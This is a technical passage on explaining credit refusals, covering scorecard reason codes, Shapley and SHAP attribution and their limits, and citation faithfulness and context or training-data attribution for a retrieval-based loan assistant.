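Many credit models are easier to test than the loan assistant. They take a fixed list of features, such as income, debts and late payments, and always calculate the same risk from the same values, so a lender can change one value and immediately see the effect. But a refusal letter in the United States has to state the principal reasons, so the lender also needs to rank the features. It can use attribution scores, which are meant to measure how much each feature contributed to the output.

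### One scorecard, two principal reasons

Suppose a lender gives points for income and credit history and approves anyone with at least 64. An applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for history, so the lender refuses her with a total of 50. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the lender gives as its reasons the factors on which she falls furthest below a benchmark. The Regulation B commentary offers two benchmarks, the average score on each factor among applicants near the pass mark and the average among all applicants.

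| | Income | History |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average near the pass mark | 30 | 35 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 45 |
| Her shortfall | 5 | 15 |

Her main problem is income when she is compared with people who only just qualified, but credit history when she is compared with everyone who applied. Both calculations are correct, but the average applicant has 70 points, six above the pass mark, so the comparison with all applicants partly measures her distance from a standard that the lender did not apply. That is a good reason to prefer the comparison with people who only just qualified.

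The lender may use either method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) states that lenders who comply with the commentary in good faith have legal protection, and the commentary does not require any single method. An auditor should therefore check that the lender chose its method before seeing the case. Otherwise the lender could apply both methods and send the applicant whichever reason is less awkward.

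Subtraction is enough here because a scorecard only adds points. In many newer models, the effect of one feature depends on another. A missed payment might count for more when the debt ratio is high, so the lender has to decide how much of the joint effect to attribute to each.

### Dividing a refusal between two factors

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing what a group of players gains by cooperating. When the rule is applied to a credit model, the features are the players and the change in the model's output is the gain.

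To calculate a Shapley value, start with a file that has none of the applicant's problems. Introduce her actual values one at a time, and note how much each changes the output. The amounts depend on the order, so average them over all possible orders. As a formula, the value of feature k is:

value of k = sum over all sets S without k of [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others do not. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before k.

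The two loan rules from the discussion of influence are small enough to work out by hand. Under one, either a high debt ratio or a missed payment is enough for refusal. The other requires both. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

| | Either suffices | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio introduced first | Ratio adds 1, payment adds 0 | Ratio adds 0, payment adds 1 |
| Payment introduced first | Payment adds 1, ratio adds 0 | Payment adds 0, ratio adds 1 |
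| Shapley value of each factor | ½ | ½ |
| Result if she fixes only one | Still refused | Approved |

Each factor gets one half under both rules, although the but-for answers are opposite. An applicant who learns that her debt ratio accounted for half of the refusal can't tell whether paying off her debts would get her the loan. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove a similar result about the information that features carry in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Two duplicate records of the same late payment share the credit equally, and so do two features that are informative only in combination, even though removing one feature loses no information in the first case and all of it in the second.

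The Shapley value has an advantage over leave-one-out scores because its shares add up to the whole. There is one refusal to explain in each case, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 under the rule where either factor suffices and to 2 under the rule that requires both. The Shapley value is a sensible way to apportion responsibility but a poor guide to what the applicant should do next.

A lender can report both kinds of score. To calculate exact Shapley values, it runs the model on every combination of the applicant's values and the replacements. These combinations include the files in which only one problem is missing, so the lender can also calculate the leave-one-out scores without running the model again.

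### What stands in for a missing feature

The calculation above used a debt ratio of 35% and a clean payment record as its baseline, the starting point it treated as problem-free. A baseline can be a single record or a whole population, and the scores measure the applicant's distance from it.

SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a population as its baseline. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average prediction. Exact calculation takes too long with many features, so the software usually estimates the scores from samples of feature combinations and population records.

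Both common ways to fill in the unknown features can cause problems. If the software draws them independently of the known ones, it can create impossible records, such as a person who owes $9,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit but has used 10% of that limit. If it draws them from people who resemble the applicant, the records are realistic, but a feature the model doesn't use can receive a large score because it is correlated with one the model uses. A refusal letter based on such a score could break Regulation B's rule that the stated reasons must describe factors actually scored.

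*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler procedure for refusal letters. The researchers worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. They fill in missing values from a single record that the model would approve, a method called Baseline Shapley. With ten features, this requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations. They consider up to 20 features manageable. Twenty features require about a million calculations, but each takes only one run of a conventional credit model.

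Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated credit card data. The model refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%, and one applicant's is 29.4%. For the baseline, they use the 75th percentile of each feature, a profile with a default probability of 1.6%. They measure the gap between the applicant and the baseline in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The applicant's log-odds are −0.876 and the baseline's are −4.117, so the scores must add up to 3.241. The length of her credit history accounts for 1.928 of this, or 59.5%, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounts for 1.010, or 31.2%.

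Most of the gap has little to do with the refusal. The log-odds at the 25% cutoff are about −1.099, so the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. The other 93% of the gap lies between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one. A baseline closer to the cutoff might give the same two reasons, but the calculation doesn't show that it would.

Even a rule that the baseline must be near the cutoff leaves some choice. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, her late payments were the main reason for refusal. They then compared her with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who were using 27% of their credit on average. Her use of credit became the main reason, although neither her record nor the model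 had changed. Comparing her with similar people removes much of the difference in late payments, so other differences carry more weight in the explanation.

The lender also has to decide which features to score together. Another applicant in the Wells Fargo data has a default probability of 85.8%. When the features are scored separately, the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue make the two largest contributions. A letter limited to two reasons would list the same problem twice. When Nair and colleagues combined the three features about overdue accounts, the group accounted for 75.7% of the gap and the length of the credit history for 30.2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Grouping makes the reasons more useful, but a group can be too broad. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large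 score for "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a feature's contribution to the score from the information it adds about default. Once a lender knows about late payments and credit inquiries, the share of available credit in use may add little, even if the model gives it a lot of weight. The refusal letter should still name it, because it lowered the applicant's chances. An audit of the model should assess whether the lender was right to give it so much weight.

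### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

A refused applicant who sees a high score for her debt ratio will probably assume that a slightly lower ratio would have reduced her predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution scores don't generally support this kind of inference. Their theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baseline.
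- **Linearity.** If the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- **A sufficiently rich class of models.** The class must include models that combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks can do this.
- **A distant baseline.** The baseline includes some values outside the range around the applicant that the user is asking about.

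SHAP and Baseline Shapley both meet the conditions of completeness and linearity. A user might want to distinguish between two ways the model could behave near the applicant, such as the risk rising or falling as her debt ratio increases. The theorem implies that any test based only on the scores is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing. In that case, the test's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

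Two invented models with a single feature show why:

| Debt ratio | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 41% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 43% (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 45% | 0.74 | 0.66 |

By completeness, the debt ratio gets a score of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 in both models. If the applicant reduces her ratio to 41%, her risk falls in model A and rises in model B. The score depends only on the predicted risks at her current ratio and at the baseline ratio, so it doesn't show whether a small reduction would lower her risk.

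A lender could rule out model B by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as the debt ratio rises. Nair and colleagues recommend such constraints for credit models, partly because it would be hard to justify refusing someone for having too little debt. The applicant would then know the direction of the effect without looking at the score, but not its size. A third model could predict a risk of 0.70 for every debt ratio from 41% to 45% and still produce a score of 0.30. She would then gain nothing by reducing her ratio to 41%.

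A score of zero can be just as misleading. If an applicant's postcode scores zero, moving her to a nearby postcode could still have changed the decision, so an auditor can't infer from the score that the move would have made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers made this kind of inference when they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion for joining the trial had no effect on the survival results.

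The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 cases at random, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features to which the output was sensitive. Some simpler methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The networks were small, so the results don't show how SHAP would perform on a bank's model, but the bank should not assume that it works.

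Despite the theorem, an auditor can still find out how a model's output responds to each feature. In a linear model, the scores show this. For very small changes, the slope of the model at the applicant's values is enough. For larger ones, the auditor can change the values and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can shift the output by more than 1%. The test would never give a false alarm and would detect a real effect over 90% of the time, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. A conventional credit model can complete that many runs quickly.

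Attribution scores therefore suit the American duty better than the European one. A letter stating principal reasons explains the gap between the applicant and people who passed, and the scores divide that gap among the inputs. To produce the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested, the lender has to vary the applicant's data and see how the result changes.

### One hundred versions of a credit model

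Lenders retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves some randomness. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) tested how much this randomness affects SHAP. Lin and Wang used the XGBoost software to train 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, converted into 79 features. The models differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate. Lin and Wang ranked the features in each model by the total size of their SHAP values across all customers.

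The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The same feature came last in all 100. Ranks in the middle varied much more. Whether a customer was carrying a balance from month to month in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775. That is close to full agreement, but it summarises all 79 features and doesn't show how much individual ones moved.

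Stability at the top of the rankings matters most for a letter that states only the most important reasons, but the feature that most often ranked third did so in only 56 models. The rankings describe the average customer. The main reason for refusing a particular applicant could be a feature that ranks 30th overall, and the study did not measure how stable the rankings are for individual applicants.

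SHAP may have described every model correctly even if the ranking is unstable, because models that weigh the features differently should get different scores. But only one of those models was used to refuse the applicant. If the lender has since replaced it, the new version's scores may suggest reasons that had little effect on her refusal.

### Ranking the explanations

If two methods give different reasons, the lender could try to measure which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that this may only move the disagreement from the explanations to the measures of faithfulness. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they consider infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in the output when somebody alters the inputs.

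They construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Suppose that the output measures how strongly the model favours refusal, and that the features are a high debt ratio, a missed payment, a short credit history and many recent inquiries. Replacing each one alone with a harmless value lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations each assign scores to the four features and name the two with the highest scores:

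| Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output lost if only these remain (lower is better) | Output lost if these are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, missed payment | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Missed payment, short history | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Short history, inquiries | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The explanation that names the debt ratio and the missed payment predicts the effect of each single change perfectly, but those two features alone produce an output of only 1, because the debt ratio has most of its effect in combination with the other features. A lender could defend its preferred explanation by reporting only the criterion that ranks it best.

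Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the criteria test different claims, and that some no longer fit once the purpose of an explanation is clear. They think the legal setting of a refusal letter can narrow the choice of criteria, and they use the Wells Fargo procedure to test how far.

The law gives fairly clear guidance on the baseline. The procedure allows the benchmark that Shanklin and colleagues favour, which is near the approval threshold, but its illustration uses a profile with a 1.6% default risk, far from that threshold.

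The law gives much less guidance on joint effects. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to the short history and the high credit use, so a letter with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the letter would give her no reason to check that figure.

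Ranking the factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail wherever either of two factors is enough to cause a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which approach should decide the order of the reasons. A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by presenting a joint effect as one reason, such as "a short credit history combined with high use of available credit". The applicant would then know that the two factors acted together, which she could not learn from a ranking of single factors.

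### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to read. In the scorecard example, the applicant has 50 points and needs 64, so 14 more points from any source would be enough. The attribution scores are also easy to calculate, because in a model that only adds points, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the baseline's.

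Even when a lender can read the model, the principal reason for a refusal can depend on the benchmark, as it did with the scorecard. But the lender can show the applicant her points and both averages, so she can see why the two answers differ.

Nair and colleagues found no visible loss of accuracy when they made a neural network follow common-sense rules about credit risk. Their result bears on the usual objection to simple models, that they predict default less accurately, so lenders refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. They compared two networks on simulated data. One could fit any pattern, while the other had to respect common-sense directions for six of the ten features, for example that more overdue accounts never lower the risk. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly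 chosen non-defaulter. In a test on 5,000 new simulated customers, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the free one 0.787, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is only weak evidence about scorecards. A constrained neural network is easier to defend than an unconstrained one, but nobody can read its decisions from a table. A scorecard can also miss patterns that matter. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, using more of the available credit normally raises the risk of default, but it lowers the risk for some people whose credit files are younger than about 39 months. A scorecard with one column of points for credit use can't represent both patterns. Sudjianto and Burakov built this pattern into their data, so the simulation doesn't show how often scorecards miss such patterns in practice.

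A lender could handle such a case by adding a table that gives points for each combination of credit use and file age. The model would still be readable, though the lender would again have to decide how to describe a joint effect in the letter. Before accepting a model that nobody can read, the lender should compare both models on its own past loans. A gain of one percentage point in AUC may not be worth much if the lender can't tell applicants what to change.

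Nair and colleagues have a different objection to scorecards, which is that they often sort people into bands. Two applicants with debt ratios of 39.9% and 40.1% can get quite different points, and the paper argues that a lender can't justify this to the one who gets fewer. Nair and colleagues prefer models in which the risk changes smoothly. The jump between bands may well be unfair, but it is easy to explain, and the applicant knows exactly which figure to aim for. Even with a smooth model, a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions will have a jump at the pass mark.

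The bank in the loan case could combine the two kinds of model by having the assistant read the documents and fill in a scorecard, which would then make the recommendation. The scorecard would have no field for the neighbourhood and so would give it no points. The neighbourhood could still influence how the assistant fills in the other fields, such as whether the assistant counts irregular earnings as income, so the auditor would have to compare those entries with the documents.

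## Tracing an answer to retrieved passages and training data

A bank can have its loan assistant cite the lending policy. A search tool retrieves passages from the policy, the software numbers them, and the assistant puts a number after each claim, as in "The bank may refuse applicants with a debt ratio above 40% [2]." The decision log then holds the passages, the claim and the citation, so an auditor can confirm that passage 2 gives the 40% limit. But the assistant may not have taken the figure from that passage. Its training text probably includes many lending policies, so it could have produced the limit from what it learned in training and cited a passage that happened to agree.

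The difference matters when the policy changes. If the bank raises the limit to 45%, an assistant that relies on the passage will stop refusing people for a ratio of 43%, but one that relies on memory may continue to do so. No one could have predicted this from the logs recorded before the change.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses definitions from a 2025 paper by Jonas Wallat and colleagues. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. When a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

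To measure how often models answer from memory, Abbas and colleagues edited the evidence and asked again:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it throughout the passages with a false value.
3. Ask the same question. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it used its memory.

They discarded cases in which the model gave neither value. In one test, they changed the passages to date the first iPhone to 1967, and the model answered "June 29, 1967" and cited two of the altered passages. In another, the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model answered 1037, the date it had learned in training, but cited two passages that gave 1866.

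They ran this test on six open models, with 800 questions each and five passages per question:

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights gave citations for 93% to 98% of the claims they took from the passages, and for about the same share of the claims they made from memory. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

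All six models are small by current standards. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama's rate was nearly twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size, so extrapolating to a model like GPT-6 Astra would be rash. A bank can run the replacement test on a commercial model because the test requires only the model's answers.

### How far to change the value

The measured rate depends heavily on how far the false value is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues changed a year by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B still gave its memorized answer in 4.6% of cases. The rate was 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years, which the table uses, and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. The smallest shift is the fairest test, because it is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence.

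In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model repeated the false value from the edited passages but also gave the value it had learned in training and disputed the source. Asked when the television series *Jersey Shore* ended, it answered 2029, as the passages did, and added that this could be an error. The table counts such answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

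An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could still find the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers then wrongly counted its answer as coming from memory. Human reviewers revealed the mistake when they disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 cases, 15 of them because of a leftover value like this. Correcting it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a later check on the largest Qwen model, the majority vote of three reviewers agreed with 82.8% of the labels.

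An auditor of the loan assistant could change the 40% limit to 45% and see which figure the assistant gives. The auditor would have to change the limit everywhere it appears, including headings and the bank's standing instructions, or the result could be wrong for the same reason.

A harder problem is that the original passages and the model's memory usually agree. Either one may then be enough to produce the answer, as with the two sufficient grounds for refusing a loan. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Deleting the passages would have left those 191 values unchanged, even though editing the passages changed them. Whether the passages influenced the answer therefore depends on which comparison the auditor makes, so the auditor has to state the comparison in the report.

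### Checking citations for support

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores would reveal the claims from memory. They measured this by the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory scores lower than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six models, and guessing gives 0.5. Three other entailment models did no better.

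The paper attributes this result to post-rationalisation, in which the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. None of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for claims from memory contained the value in the claim, compared with 96.5% for the other cited claims. A plain text search for the number would have found the mismatches that the entailment model missed.

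The paper's argument holds for ordinary use, where nobody has edited the passages. If passage 2 gives the 40% limit, even a perfect checker will approve the citation, wherever the model got the figure. Support checks are still worth running because they can find citations to passages that don't support the claim.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims made from memory without editing anything. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and reached an average AUC of 0.79. But even at its best setting, a warning system built on such a signal would have been wrong more often than right.

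### Removing passages and scoring the answer

Instead of asking where a single figure came from, an auditor can score every passage by how much it contributed to the answer. This is called context attribution. The simplest method applies the leave-one-out test to the logarithm of the answer's probability:

score of passage i = log P(answer | full context) − log P(answer | context without passage i)

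The model calculates how probable the logged answer would have been under each altered context, without writing a new answer. This takes one run per context, instead of the hundreds needed to estimate a refusal rate by counting. If the assistant reasoned before answering, though, the auditor has to decide whether to hold the logged reasoning fixed. Holding it fixed can hide a passage's influence, because the reasoning may already repeat what the passage said.

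The score uses a logarithm because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which becomes tiny for long texts. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. If removing the policy passage cuts the probability of the token "40" from 0.9 to 0.09, the probability of the sentence falls by a factor of ten, and the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The score would be the same in an answer of 200 tokens, where the plain difference in probability would be too small to notice.

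Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score all the parts of a context together. Their method uses ablation, which means removing parts of the input and running the model again:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal chance.
3. Calculate the probability p of the original answer for each subset, and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.
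4. Find the weights that best predict these logits from the sentences present:

logit of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The variable v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's attribution score. The constant b is the predicted logit when no sentence is present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets small weights to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method needed 32 ablations.

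Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the weights could predict the effect of new random removals. On three sets of tasks and two small models, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. It also ranked an instruction hidden in the context as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, which would help an auditor who suspects that a document in the loan file contains such an instruction.

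Context attribution can also find a passage that the model misread. For example, the policy's rule on missed payments only calls for an explanation, but the assistant might treat it as a ground for refusal. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, because no passage supports that claim. ContextCite could still identify the rule that led to the mistake.

### What the scores cost

ContextCite needs 32 to 256 runs for each answer, which is practical for one complaint but takes a lot of computation if a bank does it for every decision. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore replaces most of the ablations with attention weights, which a language model calculates anyway as it generates each token. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the model calculates them in many separate units called heads. Averaging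 the weights across heads gives good attribution scores for some models and poor ones for others, because heads do different jobs. The paper's method, AT2, uses ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. It can then score new answers without further ablations, and its scores were about as good as those of methods that perform ablations for every answer.

| Method | Extra model runs per answer | Access required |
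|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One for each passage | Probability of a given text |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Probability of a given text |
| AT2, once trained | None | Attention weights |
| Replacing a fact | One new answer for each fact | The answer only |

Providers of closed models generally don't expose attention weights, and according to Abbas and colleagues, the leading ones don't expose the necessary probabilities either. A bank that wants to use these methods may therefore need an open-weight model.

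The tool by Cheng and colleagues, which looks for relevant evidence rather than influence, also relies on attention. It added 2% to 7% to decision time. Leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower, and ContextCite with 128 ablations was 68 to 88 times slower. A bank could use a method this fast to screen all its decisions and reserve ablations for the disputed ones. AT2's score predicts what an ablation would show, based on other files, so an auditor who can still run the ablation should not rely on the score alone to judge a refusal.

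None of these methods guarantees that its scores are accurate. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee for leave-one-out scores. They give each token a dial that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, removed. Their algorithm calculates how the output responds when the dials move slightly in random directions, and uses this to estimate what would happen if each dial went all the way to 1. To keep every error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations has to grow in proportion to

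√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This number does not depend on the length of the prompt. With ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215 whether the loan file has 5,000 tokens or 500,000. The actual number of evaluations is a constant multiple of that, and each takes longer than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this kind can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee assumes that the model is stable, roughly meaning that the joint effects of tokens shrink quickly as more tokens are involved. The evidence for this is thin so far. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 passages on a model with a billion weights and found a pattern consistent with stability. They concede that removing each passage in turn may be faster for such a short prompt.

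### Three copies of the lending policy

Leave-one-out scores miss repeated facts for the same reason they miss two sufficient grounds for a refusal. If the search tool returns the 40% limit from the policy manual, a summary for branch staff and a set of training slides, all three passages score zero, because removing any one leaves the limit in the other two.

Other methods give each copy some credit, but the amount varies. Suppose the assistant's answer has a logit of 3 (95% probability) if at least one copy is present and −1 (27%) if none are. Together, the copies raise the logit by 4. ContextCite's random subsets drop each copy half the time, so before LASSO shrinks the weights, each copy's weight is 4 multiplied by the probability that all the others are missing. Shapley values divide the 4 logits equally among the copies.

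| Copies in the context | Leave-one-out score of each | Linear fit, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If there are five copies of the policy, LASSO might well set all five weights to zero. The auditor would then conclude that the policy played no part in the answer, even though the answer would be improbable without it.

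Yuan and colleagues found this effect in practice. When a document contained a second copy of the relevant fact, the passage that the benchmark listed as the answer's location received only about a third of its usual ContextCite score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Similarly, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that leave-one-out scores give duplicated facts too little credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these scores fall to zero when each AI agent in a team has a clone.

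Repetition is especially common in the documents a bank uses. In the sample Yuan and colleagues examined, the answers to 14 of 26 questions about financial reports (54%) also appeared outside the listed location, compared with 4% for questions about tutorial slides.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for repetitive contexts that credits each passage only with information the rest of the context doesn't supply. This prevents a passage from gaining importance through repetition, but the paper proves that two exact duplicates both score zero. That result conflicts with the paper's own example, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the explanation is supposed to credit the first and ignore the second. For an auditor, a measure that credits neither duplicate has the same defect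 as leave-one-out.

A better remedy is to remove all the copies together and report one score for the fact. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a model that writes down the fact, searches the document for other places that state it, and checks each one before masking it. When they masked only the listed location, 76% to 86% of previously correct answers stayed correct. That fell to 32% to 38% with the automatic method, and to 20% to 24% when they masked every copy listed in their annotations, which a language model had made under a written protocol. The automatic search still missed almost half of the pages with copies, so an auditor should also look for them by hand, which is feasible for one loan file.

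### Facts the model already knows

Parametric memory can act as another copy of the information in retrieved passages, and deleting those passages from the context doesn't remove it. If the model has already learned that lenders often use a 40% limit, removing every policy passage may barely change the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling what the models knew. They trained three open models further on cybersecurity texts and applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after this training. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts kept out of the training.

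The training changed which passages ranked highest, and scores generally fell for three of the four methods. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether the model had seen each passage's content in training. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% by chance. On other tasks, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removing passages very well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 on one model. ContextCite measured influence accurately, but a low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

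Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to help readers find evidence. But an auditor who asks about influence should expect the score to fall, since removing the passage changes the output less when the model has already learned its content.

To distinguish the two meanings of a low score, the auditor can run the assistant without any policy passages. If it still gives the 40% limit, it can supply the figure from memory. Replacing 40% with 45% in the passages shows which source prevails when the passages and memory disagree. Neither test shows which source the model used when the two agreed. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal activity with and without retrieved passages, but say their method does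 not certify which source an individual answer used.

### Training data as an input

If a figure came from the model's memory, tracing it further means identifying the training documents behind it. These documents are in a sense inputs to the decision, but no decision log contains them. The model's developer processed them months or years before the applicant applied, and usually only the developer has them. A datasheet, if one exists, describes the collection as a whole rather than individual documents.

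The same definition of influence applies to training data, so the ideal test is to remove a document, retrain the model and ask the same question. For a large language model, each document tested would require another training run, which may cost many millions of dollars. Training is also partly random, so comparing one run with the document to one run without it isn't enough.

Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

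change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a positive result means the answer would have been less probable without the document. The number of training documents is n. Each g is a gradient, which lists, for each of the model's weights, how much the loss on that text would change if that weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, removing one document moves the weights only a little in that direction.

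A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. It learns a debt limit by averaging the limits in its three training documents (36%, 38% and 46%), which gives 40%. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the third document is 40 − 46 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this document would change the learned limit by −6/3 = −2 percentage points, to 38%. The actual average of the other two is 37%. With 1,000 documents, the predicted change would be −6/1,000 and the actual change −6/999, so the error would be negligible.

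The formula relies on three assumptions:

- Training reached a minimum of the loss, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from there.
- Removing the document moves the weights only slightly.
- Retraining would lead back to nearly the same minimum.

Averaging numbers satisfies the first and third exactly. Large language models satisfy none of them reliably, because developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum and many different sets of weights work about equally well. The Hessian is also far too large to store, since it would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers handle this by approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients, or adding up a document's effects over the course of training.

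Newer methods drop some of these assumptions. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom presented in 2025, differentiates through the whole training process, so it doesn't need training to end at a minimum. But the training run must be repeatable step by step, so only the developer can use the method on most commercial models. Sam Gunn's 2026 work, which Liaw and colleagues built on, guarantees that for stable training processes, the number of training runs needed to predict the effects of k different deletions grows roughly in proportion to log(k)/ε². For a million deletions and an error of 0.05, that is about 5,500 runs, ignoring constants, which is far fewer than a million but still impractical for a frontier model.

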